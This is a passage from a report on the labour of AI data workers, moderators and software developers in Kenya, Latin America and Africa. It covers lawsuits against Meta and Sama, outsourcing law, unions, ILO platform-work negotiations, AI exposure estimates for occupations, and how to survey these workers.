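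The moderators' responsibility claim against Meta was still unresolved in mid-November 2026. At that time, Ngugi (2026) reported on a new campaign by The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. The organisation wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

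### Pay claims and newer lawsuits

In December 2024 the moderators added a claim about pay. Muthoni (2024), in *Kenyans working for Facebook paid far less than others, court told*, reports that 185 of them allege they had lower pay and worse medical cover than colleagues in Europe and the United States. Sama's founder, Leila Janah, had defended local pay levels by arguing that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets". International companies commonly pay less in poorer countries, so the claim will probably depend on whether the court treats a moderator in Nairobi and one in Dublin as employees of the same company.

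In 2026 another 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*), or 120 million shillings each. Two Sama workers' contracts provided 60,000 shillings a month. At that rate, it would take about 167 years to earn 120 million shillings, so lost wages can explain only a small part of the claim. The rest must be for trauma and mistreatment, which are harder to value in money.

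A related lawsuit concerns posts that moderators failed to remove. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, allege that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray. One of the Ethiopians is Abrham Meareg, whose father, a chemistry professor, was killed by gunmen three weeks after a post had incited people against him. The petitioners want Meta to hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages and cultures, which would create jobs for the skills that data workers say employers ignore. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. The court scheduled arguments about new evidence for 12 November 2026.

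The sum of $1.6 billion appears in reports of both disputes. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, wrote that the dismissed moderators were seeking this amount, while Nothias describes it as a fund for victims of hateful content. One of these accounts may have confused the two lawsuits, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of what the moderators might receive.

### Kenya's rules on outsourcing

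On the contract alone, Sama was the employer and Meta was its customer, but Meta could also be considered an employer if control over the work counts, because Motaung's lawyers say its software measured moderators' screen time and movement. SOMO's *Kenya: the human cost of Big Tech's power* reports his argument that Meta used outsourcing to distance itself from responsibility. A ruling in his favour would probably worry foreign companies that set targets for outsourced staff in Kenya.

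The Kenyan government wants those companies to stay. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) describes how the lawsuits came to the president's attention. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill of 2024 proposed to make the outsourcing firm, rather than its client, answer for employees' claims. The Senate passed it, and a group of workers challenged it in the High Court. *Kenya: Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* (Nderi, 2025) reports the workers' claim that technology companies lobbied for the bill in response to the cases against Meta and Sama.

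A reasonable argument for the bill is that a client that fears lawsuits in Nairobi can send the work to Manila, leaving Kenyan graduates without those jobs. The argument against it is that the client often sets the price, the targets and the deadline. If only Sama is liable, Meta has less reason to pay for a slower pace of work or better counselling, and Sama may not be able to afford them. A compromise would make the client liable only for what it controls, such as exposure to violent videos, and the outsourcing firm liable for late wages.

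Three other Kenyan rulings from 2026 could help data workers who have an employer, although none of them concerned AI:

- Employers can't use repeated short contracts to deny people the rights of permanent staff, as the Court of Appeal ruled on 24 July in a case against Embu County. Kamau (2026), in *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers*, reports that the court looked at the reality of the job over the wording of the contract. This resembles the position of Sama employees whose contracts were renewed three or more times, though a company can argue that its jobs last only as long as a client's project.
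- Outsourced workers can join unions and benefit from collective agreements where they work, according to Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. This should help a bank's outsourced clerks if the bank already has an agreement. It does little for a moderator whose client has no agreement in Kenya.
- Restructuring alone doesn't justify layoffs, as Ndege (2026), in *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs*, reports. Developers at start-ups may gain from this. Sama's staff may not, since losing a major client is a stronger reason for redundancies.

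All three depend on having an employer, so they leave out the self-employed labeller at home.

### The French notice to Teleperformance

The telecommunications branch of the CGT, a large French trade union confederation, has found a way around some of these problems. In 2026 it worked with the Data Labelers Association and The Oversight Lab to serve formal notice on Teleperformance. Martial (2026), in *Workers' internationalism in action*, reports that the union will go to court unless the company protects its Kenyan staff and complies with the rules on work permits and union rights within three months. Martial's article appeared on 15 October, so the three months end by mid-January 2027.

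The notice relies on France's 2017 duty of vigilance law. The law requires very large companies based in France to identify and prevent serious human rights violations in their subsidiaries and among regular subcontractors, and to publish a plan for doing so. The CGT therefore doesn't have to prove that the Paris headquarters employed anyone in Nairobi, and the company can't object that a French court has no authority over it. Those two issues took up years in the cases against Meta.

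Martial alleges that Teleperformance employed migrants without papers in Kenya, which made them easier to pressure, and paid social security contributions late or never, which affected families' health care. He also alleges that it punished trade unionists and offered psychological support that moderators couldn't use without falling behind on their targets. Martial writes for a socialist magazine and includes no reply from the company. In 2022, Teleperformance signed an agreement with the international federation UNI Global Union that recognises its workers' right to organise. The agreement took effect first in five countries, including Colombia but not Kenya.

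A French court could order the company to improve its plan and fine it for delays. To get compensation, individual workers would have to show that the plan's failings caused them harm, which is harder. The law applies only to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Teleperformance has over 400,000, but the Paris start-ups that send shoplifting videos to Madagascar have far too few, so the annotators there can't use the law against them.

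### Data Workers United

Data Workers United, a new network that hopes to make this kind of cooperation routine, held its first event online in late November 2026, with more than a hundred participants. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, describes it as a coalition of researchers, activists and data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States. The research institute DAIR and the Berlin organisation Superrr are behind the network. Over two years they plan to offer training, connect workers and support labour disputes, and they are considering a global congress in autumn 2027.

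One participant asked how to organise where no community exists yet. A Venezuelan worker advised starting by talking to others and gathering information, and a Kenyan suggested looking for people going through the same thing. This is sensible advice for workers on microtask platforms, who may never have met a colleague.

The network names the works councils at TikTok, Majorel and Telus in Germany among its models. German law lets employees elect a council that management must consult, and in some matters management can't act without its consent. Majorel's former staff in Nairobi had no such right, so they can copy the German campaigners' methods but don't have the law that made them effective. The network also differs from a union in its funding, which comes from a philanthropic organisation linked to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Union dues would come from members and make the leaders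 answer to them. But people who earn $60 a month from data work can't pay much in dues, and without outside money the network might not exist.

### Unions of software developers

Brazil has long-established unions for software workers. In the state of São Paulo, Sindpd negotiates agreements with an association of IT employers. These agreements can set minimum salaries, and they cover employees in the sector whether or not they have joined the union. Many Brazilian developers, however, work as one-person companies that invoice a client, which usually puts them outside the agreements. In 2025 the Supreme Court suspended lawsuits over such contracts nationwide while it considered when they are lawful.

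When Brazil's government planned to privatise the country's two state-owned IT companies, Serpro and Dataprev, their workers ran a campaign called Salve Seus Dados ("save your data"), which warned that the sale would endanger citizens' personal information. President Lula's government took both companies off the privatisation list in 2023, though the change of president probably mattered more than the campaign. Still, the workers used the same argument to defend their jobs and technological sovereignty, and a union could make a similar case about who runs the government's AI systems.

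In Argentina, Unión Informática and the Asociación Gremial de Computación both organise computing workers. Argentine law gives the union that the state recognises as the most representative in a trade much stronger bargaining rights than its rivals. Many software companies have applied the shop workers' collective agreement to their programmers or left them without one. Neither practice helps freelancers who earn dollars from US clients, and they may not want a union whose main task is to negotiate wages in pesos.

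**Chile and Uruguay.** Differences in bargaining law probably matter as much as differences in developers' attitudes. In Uruguay, councils of employers, unions and the government set minimum pay for whole sectors, so an employee of a small software firm has some protection. In Chile, bargaining mostly happens company by company, so ten programmers at a Santiago start-up would have to organise themselves, and each might find it easier to change jobs.

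African developers more often have professional bodies than unions of their own. South Africa's Institute of Information Technology Professionals promotes standards and training but doesn't negotiate salaries. Broader campaigns use the term "tech worker" for other groups. Pollicy's *Beyond The Hustle* introduces a manifesto on "African tech and data work". Its examples of tech jobs are data labelling, content moderation, ride-hailing and delivery. It notes that women face harassment and bias at work on top of unpaid work at home. A woman who programs for a bank in Kampala may face the same harassment, but a campaign focused on platforms and outsourcing firms offers her little.

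Developers' unions have yet to settle whether they should bargain over AI. They could ask for notice before a company introduces a coding assistant, limits on software that monitors staff, or the right to refuse work on surveillance. The first two demands resemble ordinary bargaining over working conditions, but employers are likely to resist the third much harder because it would give employees a say over the product.

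### Platform laws and the International Labour Organization

Several Latin American countries now regulate platform work, but they wrote their laws for couriers and drivers, not for people who work online for clients abroad, such as a woman in Bogotá who outlines pedestrians in images for a German carmaker. Chile's 2022 law covers services that people carry out in a specific geographic area. Mexico's reform, which took effect in 2025, applies to work that requires the worker's physical presence, and treats those who earn at least the minimum wage through a platform as employees. Uruguay's 2025 law covers deliveries and passenger transport, and Colombia's labour reform of the same year covers delivery platforms.

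This is because couriers are visible and can block a street, and the delivery company needs to operate locally. A microtask platform's operator may have no office or customers in the country, and it can close accounts there, as Remotasks did in Kenya. A government that tried to enforce a minimum wage would risk losing the work altogether unless other countries did the same.

International rules could reduce that risk. In June 2025 the conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, decided to negotiate a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation on platform work, with final negotiations scheduled for June 2026. The 2025 text covered both online and location-based work, and both employees and the self-employed. That scope would include microtask workers, whom the Latin American laws leave out.

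An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it. If Brazil ratified one and the United States didn't, Brazil would have to protect its workers from companies largely outside its jurisdiction. It could still require platforms to register, pay for accepted work and explain why they close accounts, and it could block those that refuse. The convention would do little for staff of outsourcing firms, whose employer isn't a platform, or for developers who find foreign clients directly. Households like María and Rogelio's, where several relatives share the work, would be hard to protect even under a well-written convention.

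## How AI is changing demand for these jobs

Unions and labour laws can help these workers only while clients keep buying their work. AI can now write code, answer customers' questions and label text, so clients may buy less of this work, or more if it becomes cheaper. Researchers usually start by measuring exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with.

### Calculating exposure

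The ILO publishes an index of occupations' exposure to generative AI. For the current version, described in *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) asked 1,640 employed people in Poland how far AI could automate tasks in their line of work. Experts reviewed a sample of the answers, and an AI model then used the results to score each task in the international classification of occupations from 0 to 1. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores.

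Suppose a call-centre agent has four tasks, with these invented scores:

- answering routine questions: 0.7
- updating customers' records: 0.6
- writing a summary of each call: 0.7
- settling disputes over refunds: 0.3

The average is 2.3 ÷ 4, or about 0.58. That puts the job in the second-highest of the index's four exposure groups, which covers averages from 0.5 up to 0.6. To reach the highest group, an occupation needs an average of at least 0.6 and tasks with similar scores.

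The index weights every task equally because the classification doesn't record how long each one takes. If this agent spent 70% of her day on disputes and 10% on each of the other tasks, her weighted score would be 0.41, which would put her job one group lower.

| Occupation in the ILO index | Average score | Standard deviation | Exposure group (4 is highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerks | 0.70 | 0.03 | 4 |
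| Contact centre salespeople | 0.61 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Web and multimedia developers | 0.60 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Contact centre information clerks | 0.58 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Software developers | 0.53 | 0.07 | 3 |
| Coding and proofreading clerks | 0.51 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Systems analysts | 0.49 | 0.05 | 2 |

The classification dates from 2008 and has no entry for data labellers or content moderators. A researcher would get quite different scores by treating labellers as data entry clerks (0.70) or as coding clerks (0.51), who sort information into categories. The scores also describe AI at the start of 2025, and models have become much better at programming since then, so the scores for developers are probably too low.

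Even a perfect exposure score couldn't predict job losses, because they also depend on how much work clients send. In a hypothetical call centre, 100 agents each settle 100 requests a week, and AI raises that to 150 each. If clients still send 10,000 requests a week, 67 agents can handle them. If a lower price leads clients to send 20,000, the centre needs about 133 agents. If the main client installs its own chatbot, the centre may need hardly any. The exposure score is the same in all three cases. Gmyrek and colleagues give the example of American bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines made branches cheaper to run. They treat exposure as an upper limit on the share of jobs that AI could affect.

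### What changes outside the United States

Most research of this kind uses an American database of tasks. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024) combines an earlier version of the ILO scores with household surveys from Latin America and the Caribbean. Between 30% and 40% of jobs had some exposure to AI, but only 2% to 5% were open to automation. Another 8% to 12% stood to become more productive, and 14% to 21% could fall into either group.

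The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* estimates who uses a computer at work. It finds that nearly half of the jobs that generative AI could make more productive, about 17 million, are held back because the worker doesn't use one. But developers and call-centre staff work at computers, so a poor country's low average exposure to AI is little reassurance to them.

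Lower wages reduce the savings from automation. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta note that a basic licence for a tool like ChatGPT costs $20 to $30 a month. That is less than 1% of the pay of an American who earns $4,000 a month, but about a fifth of what many annotators in Madagascar earn. A local employer has less reason to buy the tool than a foreign client, which compares the cost of AI with the contractor's price. That price can be several times the annotator's wage.

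Informal work makes job losses harder to see. A Brazilian who loses an office job and starts selling food still counts as employed. Ipea (2026), a Brazilian government research institute, reports that seasonally adjusted employment reached a record 103.4 million in February. AI has therefore not caused a general collapse in employment, but developers are such a small share of workers that they could be doing badly without visibly affecting the total.

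The white paper *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* (2024) came out of a November 2023 workshop in Nairobi, with organisers from Microsoft, Lelapa AI and several universities. Citing research from the International Monetary Fund, it predicted that AI would affect African economies later than others because so many Africans work in farming or informal jobs. That may be right for the continent as a whole, but a call centre in Nairobi that works for a British company will be affected when that company adopts AI, even if Kenyan firms adopt it slowly.

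### Junior developers and outsourcing contracts

The clearest evidence on junior developers comes from the United States. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, analysed nearly all American online job advertisements. After ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to those for senior ones, while mechanical engineering showed no such change. Because the figure is relative, it could reflect, for example, a 6% fall in junior vacancies and a 10% rise in senior ones.

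Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). The gap was 15% a year earlier and is mainly due to reduced hiring. However, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Chandar, who found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a large household survey, and Johnston and Makridis, who found average employment gains in exposed sectors.

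Brazil shows a similar age pattern. In *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, Duque used national household surveys from early 2022 to mid-2025. He predicted people's exposure to generative AI from the jobs that people with similar characteristics, such as age, sex, education and place, held before ChatGPT. Among people aged 18 to 29, the more exposed fell increasingly behind the less exposed in employment and pay. For older groups, the effects were mostly close to zero.

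Duque doesn't observe whether anyone's employer used AI, and doesn't report results for developers separately. Anything else that hurt educated young people in cities could produce the same pattern. He adjusts the results for earlier trends, but has only about three quarters of data from before ChatGPT's release. If he misjudged the trend by 0.1 percentage points a quarter, the error would grow to 1.1 points by mid-2025. The finding is plausible, especially given the American results, but it is weak evidence that AI was the cause.

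De Souza (2025), in *A.I. in the Office and the Factory*, better isolates the cause by using outside changes in the cost of developing AI software in Brazil. He finds that AI reduced office employment, especially among young people who process data, but increased employment among young and low-skilled production workers. The office result may be more relevant to data workers than to programmers.

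The share of Brazilian employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 20% between 2003 and 2022, according to an article from the Chicago Fed, which also published de Souza's paper. Both findings can be true, since an occupation can grow for other reasons while AI slows its growth. The 20% rise also came before chatbots became widespread.

Industry sources are more optimistic. Inteli's *2026 Technology Career Study* (2026) reports Brazil needed 665,000 technology professionals between 2019 and 2024 but had only about 464,000 available. Inteli is a college that trains such professionals, and the figures come from an industry association. They also don't separate junior from senior staff. Brazil could easily have too few experienced engineers and too many beginners, a pattern like the one founders in African cities described.

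Job advertisements don't show clearly how AI is changing demand. In PwC's *Barômetro de Empregos de IA 2026* (2026), the number of advertisements in 2025 was about 2.7 times the 2021 number for both the quarter of Brazilian occupations most exposed to AI and the quarter least exposed. The most exposed group was the only one where advertisements didn't fall in 2025. But Brazil's total employment has recently grown by only 2% or 3% a year, so much of the increase in advertisements probably comes from employers moving their recruitment online.

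These studies cover Brazil's own labour market, but many developers in Argentina, Nigeria and Kenya work for clients abroad. An American company that hires fewer junior staff at home might replace them with an experienced Argentine contractor who uses AI, or its remaining staff might no longer need the contractor either. American vacancy data don't show which is happening, because a freelance contract in Buenos Aires usually doesn't count as an American vacancy.

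The type of contract affects who benefits when work gets faster. Suppose a software consultancy in Nairobi charges $40 an hour for a feature that takes 100 hours, and AI reduces that to 70. Its income falls from $4,000 to $2,800, and it would have to charge about $57 an hour to make up the difference. If it charges a fixed price of $4,000 instead, it keeps the full amount until the client negotiates a new contract. The South African app company that Acutt studied charged fixed prices, so it would gain at first. Its employees would gain only if managers didn't raise their monthly targets.

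### Call centres and lost contracts

Call centres have high exposure scores, and direct evidence shows that AI speeds up their work. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta cite an experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved more issues per hour. Novices and less skilled workers gained the most. A new call centre in Kampala could use such a tool to train staff faster, but its established competitors could use it to employ fewer people.

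Companies can also automate more than they intended. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year, Klarna began recruiting people again because the quality of service had suffered. Announcements like Klarna's are poor evidence of permanent job losses, particularly when a company wants to impress investors.

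Lost contracts are also hard to interpret. Sama's redundancies in Nairobi in 2026 don't by themselves show that AI replaced anyone, since Meta had moved similar work from Sama to Majorel in 2023. To attribute a lost contract to AI, researchers would need to know whether the client gave the work to another contractor or stopped paying people to do it.

Job growth is also hard to interpret. Suppose a British bank has 1,000 agents, 200 of them in Cape Town. It introduces AI, cuts the total to 700 and moves more of the remaining work to Cape Town, where it now employs 300. Its Cape Town workforce has grown by 50%, even though AI has eliminated 30% of its agent jobs overall. A South African industry body could truthfully report rapid growth, but that growth might end once the bank has no more jobs to move.

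Better translation software could weaken another advantage, speaking the client's language. French companies use contractors in Madagascar partly because the staff speak French. The ILO index gives translators and interpreters a score of 0.59, slightly above contact centre information clerks. If software could translate calls reliably, a French company could hire agents almost anywhere, which would help workers in Kampala and hurt those in Antananarivo.

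### Simple labels and specialist judgement

AI has already automated much simple labelling. Meta's *Segment Anything* project, published in 2023, trained a model to outline objects in photographs. Annotators worked with early versions of the model, and as it improved, their average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14. The finished model then drew more than 99% of the 1.1 billion outlines in the project's dataset without human help.

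Anwar and Graham visited a rural African centre where 300 workers each had a target of seven images per eight-hour shift. If software drew the outlines first and workers needed only 15 minutes to correct an image, each could finish 32 a shift. About 66 people could then do the work of 300, and clients would have to order more than four and a half times as many images to keep all 300 employed. Orders could grow that much, since cheaper labels make more projects affordable, but clients would also need fewer corrections as the software improved.

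The work left after automation can be harder on the people who do it. When filters remove obvious spam and nudity, moderators spend more of their day on ambiguous or disturbing posts. Gmyrek and colleagues warn that the remaining tasks may form a job that people can't sustain. A moderator with a target of 50 decisions a day may therefore need a lower target, but a client that has paid for the software will probably expect a higher one.

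The main reason to expect data work to survive is that AI developers still need people with specialist judgement, who can tell whether a medical answer is safe or whether a phrase is an insult in Tigrinya. Local workers have knowledge that is hard to replace where models still handle African languages worse than English.

But specialist work may employ far fewer people. At $12.50 an hour, the price *Time* reported for Sama's text labelling, a client spending $100,000 a month would get 8,000 hours of work, or about 41 full-time jobs at 195 hours a month. At $50 an hour for specialists, the same budget would pay for 2,000 hours, or about ten jobs. Spending would have to quadruple to keep the number of jobs the same, so data companies' revenue could rise while the number of data workers falls.

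The people hired for specialist work also may not be the ones who lost the simpler work. A Brazilian mother who sorts images between childcare duties may lack the qualifications clients pay extra for, and specialist projects may require fixed hours that she can't work.

### Surveys of workers and the public

Bonifácio, Schapachnik and Porto (2025), in *Generative AI and the transformation of Work in Latin America*, surveyed Brazilian employees and employers in software, customer service, sales, design and journalism in September and October 2024. They recruited through professional and business associations. The sample was small and highly educated. Of the 95 people who completed the first part, 69 finished: 46 employees and 23 employers. Most lived in the southeast. Half of the employees worked in journalism or content production, and 59% had postgraduate qualifications.

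Among the employees, 76% had tried AI for work in the previous six months, and 39% used it routinely. But 85% said their employer didn't invest in training, and 61% were teaching themselves. Saving time was the most frequently mentioned change, but employees on fixed hours may not benefit because they have to stay until the end of the day.

Few respondents reported job losses. Nine per cent of employees, or about four people, had seen a colleague dismissed because AI had taken over the work. In the executive summary, 11% of respondents reported workforce reductions. According to the discussion, that figure comes from a question for employers, but the results for that question give 4%, or about one employer. No employer reported that AI had increased the number of jobs. These answers can't provide a rate for Brazil, but among the people who replied, AI use had spread faster than training.

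*Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses a much larger sample, drawn from the general public. It analyses answers from 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries to the Latinobarómetro opinion survey in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023. It excludes Argentina because important data were missing. The survey doesn't single out developers or data workers, and the data end soon after ChatGPT's release.

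In 2018 about 84% of respondents agreed that robots could take their job or a relative's. By 2023 the figure was between 45% and 49% in each of the researchers' four groups of respondents. Most of this apparent fall is probably due to a change in wording, because the later question asked only about the respondent's own job. The 2020 and 2023 questions were nearly the same, and agreement rose between those years by no more than four percentage points in any group, which only weakly supports the researchers' view that fear was resurging.

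Cremaschi and colleagues also conclude that less educated people were more afraid. If so, the more fearful group is the less exposed one, since exposure is higher among educated people with formal jobs in cities. But positive coefficients mean more fear according to the paper's methods section and less fear according to its results section. If the methods section is right, the conclusion about education is backwards. The conclusion agrees with earlier research elsewhere, but anyone relying on it should first check the original data.

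### Whether small teams can do more with AI

In the optimistic case, AI lets a five-person company in Kampala or Recife build what once required a much larger one. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which an AI assistant cut the time programmers needed for a task by 56%. The Nairobi white paper reported that small and even micro businesses were already using tools such as ChatGPT. AI might be especially useful where experienced engineers are scarce, since it could help junior developers with work that local companies struggle to hire for.

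Faster programming speeds up only part of a company's work. If programming takes 40% of a team's time, cutting that time by 56% saves about 22% of the total, so the team can produce roughly 29% more. The team still has to find customers, agree on what to build and fix problems. Newer AI tools can help with some of this too, so the gain may now be larger, but they can't make new software affordable for a local shop.

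Competitors have the same tools. If a company in Recife can build an app with half the staff, so can one in San Francisco, and a client may build it without hiring anyone. The Recife company's advantage must come from something the tools don't provide, such as knowledge of Brazilian tax rules or a relationship with a farming cooperative. The white paper's contributors added that small firms tended to avoid free AI tools for confidential work because they didn't know whether their data would be used for training.

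A large fall in the price of custom software could bring in many small businesses in these regions that have never been able to pay for it. Pessimists often overlook this possibility and assume that demand for software is fixed. Even then, the new work might go mostly to experienced developers who can supervise AI. Khosravi and Payberah suggested that senior engineers in Rwanda had become good reviewers through years of varied projects. If companies stop hiring juniors, fewer people will get that experience, and the shortage of senior engineers could get worse.

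## What a fuller study of AI labour would have to measure

If AI cut the number of data labellers in Nairobi by a third next year, official statistics would not show it. Researchers also can't reliably compare these labellers' pay with that of labellers in Bogotá or Dakar, because they have asked different kinds of workers different questions in each place. A better study would have to decide which workers to include, what to ask all of them, and how to find those who appear on no list.

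### People, countries and languages

A fuller study should include software developers, data scientists, people who build AI for local languages, labellers, moderators, and the managers who supervise data work. Managers can often explain what a client demanded and why a contract ended, which their staff rarely know. Those building AI for local languages should be counted separately because many are volunteers.

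Researchers should ask people what work they did last week and group them by their answers, because workers describe themselves in different ways. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) recall in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that some content moderators in Kenya called themselves tech workers, while moderators in Germany argued that they were data workers. Labellers on gig platforms set themselves apart from moderators, who they thought had better legal protection. A survey advertised to "data workers" would therefore attract different occupations in different places.

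Researchers would also need to update the list of tasks regularly. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* mentions Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile who films herself doing housework so that developers can train robots. A questionnaire that lists only labelling and moderation would not record her work.

Researchers should choose the countries in advance, because otherwise they end up studying the places where workers are easiest to find. In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), Posada explains that he set out to study data work across Latin America but came to focus on Venezuela, where most of the workers he met lived. In Africa, workers are easiest to find in Kenya. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports a survey of 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025, and AlgorithmWatch published results from another survey there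 six months later.

*Planetary AI (Artificial Intelligence)*, from the University of Edinburgh's School of Social and Political Science, describes a project that includes extended visits to Brazil, Colombia, Uganda, Kenya, South Africa and India in 2026 and 2027. These visits should improve coverage of Colombia and Uganda, but none of the six is a French- or Arabic-speaking country. Argentina's freelancers, Central America, Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia and Mozambique would still need attention. Interviewers would need at least English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Arabic, Amharic and Swahili.

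### Questions for everyone

Developers and labellers should answer the same core questions, so that researchers can compare them directly.

| Topic | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Pay | Last month's earnings after rejected work, and all hours, including searching for tasks and unpaid training |
| Contract | End date, number of renewals, and whether the worker has a copy |
| Client | Who signed the contract, who sends the money, and whose product the work is for |
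| Skills | Highest qualification, languages used at work, and training in the past year |
| Health | A standard scale for depression, sleep problems, and access to a counsellor |
| Influence | The last time the worker disagreed with an instruction, and what happened next |
| Views on AI | Questions copied from national opinion surveys, plus some about the worker's own product |

A study needs three separate questions to identify the client, because one question about the employer gives unclear answers. Four people in the survey by Pidoux and colleagues named only Facebook or Meta, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had employed them directly.

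Measures of workers' education also depend on the source. Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association told Kalia (2026), in *Data Work Under Big Tech Is A Form Of Modern Slavery*, that applicants to companies like Sama risked rejection as "overqualified" if they mentioned a degree. Kinyua had trained in business administration but stated only that she had finished school. If many applicants did this, the companies' records understate how educated their staff are.

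A standard health scale would let researchers compare moderators with other young people in the same city. The PHQ-9, a common choice, has nine questions about symptoms of depression. The last is about thoughts of self-harm, so researchers who use the scale need a counsellor ready to respond. Those who can't arrange that can use the eight-question version, which omits the self-harm question.

### Why official statistics miss these workers

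In a labour force survey, interviewers visit a random sample of households and ask each adult to describe their work in a few words. The statistics office then assigns the description an occupation code, usually from a national version of the International Labour Organization's classification. Software developers have their own code (2512), but data scientists don't and may be grouped with statisticians (2120) or in a residual category of software specialists (2519).

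Data workers are even harder to identify by occupation code. A labeller may be coded as a data entry clerk (4132), a coding clerk (4413) or a miscellaneous clerk (4419), depending on how she describes her work. A moderator whose contract calls him a "customer service representative" will probably be coded as a contact centre information clerk (4222), like people who answer phones for banks. Researchers can then separate these workers from others with the same code only if the statistical office kept the original job descriptions. Combining occupation with industry doesn't help much, because the outsourcing firm may have the industry code for call centres.

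Second jobs are easy to miss too. When Koebler was on his way to interview a data labeller in Nairobi, his Uber driver told him that she also labelled data. A survey that asks only about the main job would record her as a driver. Kinyua had more reason to hide her second job. She told Kalia that she worked for the outsourcing firm CloudFactory by day, then hid in the office washroom until she could use the firm's computers for Remotasks. CloudFactory eventually found out and dismissed her.

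Breaks between projects also make employment hard to measure. A former moderator whom AlgorithmWatch calls Lilian spent months at a time "on the bench", waiting for new work. Labour force surveys generally count people as employed if they worked for at least an hour in the past week or were only briefly absent from a job. Lilian could therefore have moved in and out of the employment figures without changing employer.

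Tax records may also miss these workers. According to Kinyua, CloudFactory gave people monthly contracts and expected them to earn no more than 24,000 shillings, because anything above that was taxable.

The Weizenbaum Institute's *Ethics of Data Work* puts the number of data workers at between 154 and 435 million. The World Bank published the same range in 2023 for everyone who does gig work online, including designers and programmers, so it shouldn't be used as a count of data workers.

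Labour force surveys could produce a better count with three extra questions: whether the person had earned anything in the past month by labelling data, checking an AI system's answers or reviewing posts; whether the work came through a website or a company; and which country the client was in. Brazil's statistics office has done something similar for app work, and in late 2022 it found about 1.5 million people who did their main job through an app. For data work, the questions would have to cover side jobs too.

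The count would still be rough. Suppose one adult in 1,000 does data work and the survey reaches 20,000 adults. It would find about 20 data workers, but chance could easily make that 11 or 29. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish a country with 10,000 data workers from one with 100,000, but 20 people are too few to describe pay or health. Combining three years of quarterly surveys would yield about 240, if each round reached new households.

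### How many people to ask

The number of people a survey needs depends on how much error its users can accept. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the share being estimated, such as the proportion of moderators with contracts of under three months, and e is the acceptable error. The number 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The true share is unknown, so researchers normally use 0.5, which requires the largest sample. For an error of 5 percentage points:

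3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 384.2, or 385 people

If many teams each drew a random sample of 385 people, about 95% of them would get a result within 5 percentage points of the true figure. The size of the population hardly matters unless it is small. A study of the 1,108 people Sama made redundant in Nairobi in 2026 would need a sample of about 286 for the same precision.

Even if the 81 people in the African Content Moderators Union's survey had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 11 percentage points, and larger for questions that some people skipped. For the 134 people in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, it would have been about 8.5 points.

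Comparing groups requires surveying more people, because each group needs its own sample. If a study surveyed 385 developers in Bogotá and 385 in Nairobi, a difference of less than about 7 percentage points between the cities could be due to chance. Comparing women and men within each city as well would require an even larger sample.

Interviews are good for finding out which views and experiences exist. If one programmer in ten holds some opinion, a random sample of 26, the number Seto interviewed, has a 94% chance of including at least one person who holds it. For an opinion held by 3%, the chance is about 55%. Using 26 interviews to estimate a share would give an error of 19 points, but Seto didn't do them for that purpose. Interviews also let people explain their reasons and raise subjects the researcher hadn't thought of, so it makes sense to do them before writing a questionnaire.

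### Why the source of respondents matters more

These error figures assume random selection, which requires a sampling frame (a list or other source from which researchers draw survey participants). No such list exists for data workers, and a larger sample doesn't make up for its absence.

Suppose a fifth of all moderators have lost their jobs, and 80% of them think the company treated them unfairly, compared with 40% of those who still work there. The share among all moderators would then be 48%. A sample like the union's, in which 83% were unemployed, would put it at 73%. With 8,100 respondents instead of 81, the calculated margin of error would shrink to about 1 point, but the estimate would still be 73%.

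If a survey includes too many moderators who lost their jobs, researchers could correct it by giving current staff more weight, but they would need to know how many moderators lost their jobs, and they usually don't. The correction also wouldn't help if the current staff who answer a union's survey are unhappier than their colleagues.

| Source of respondents | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
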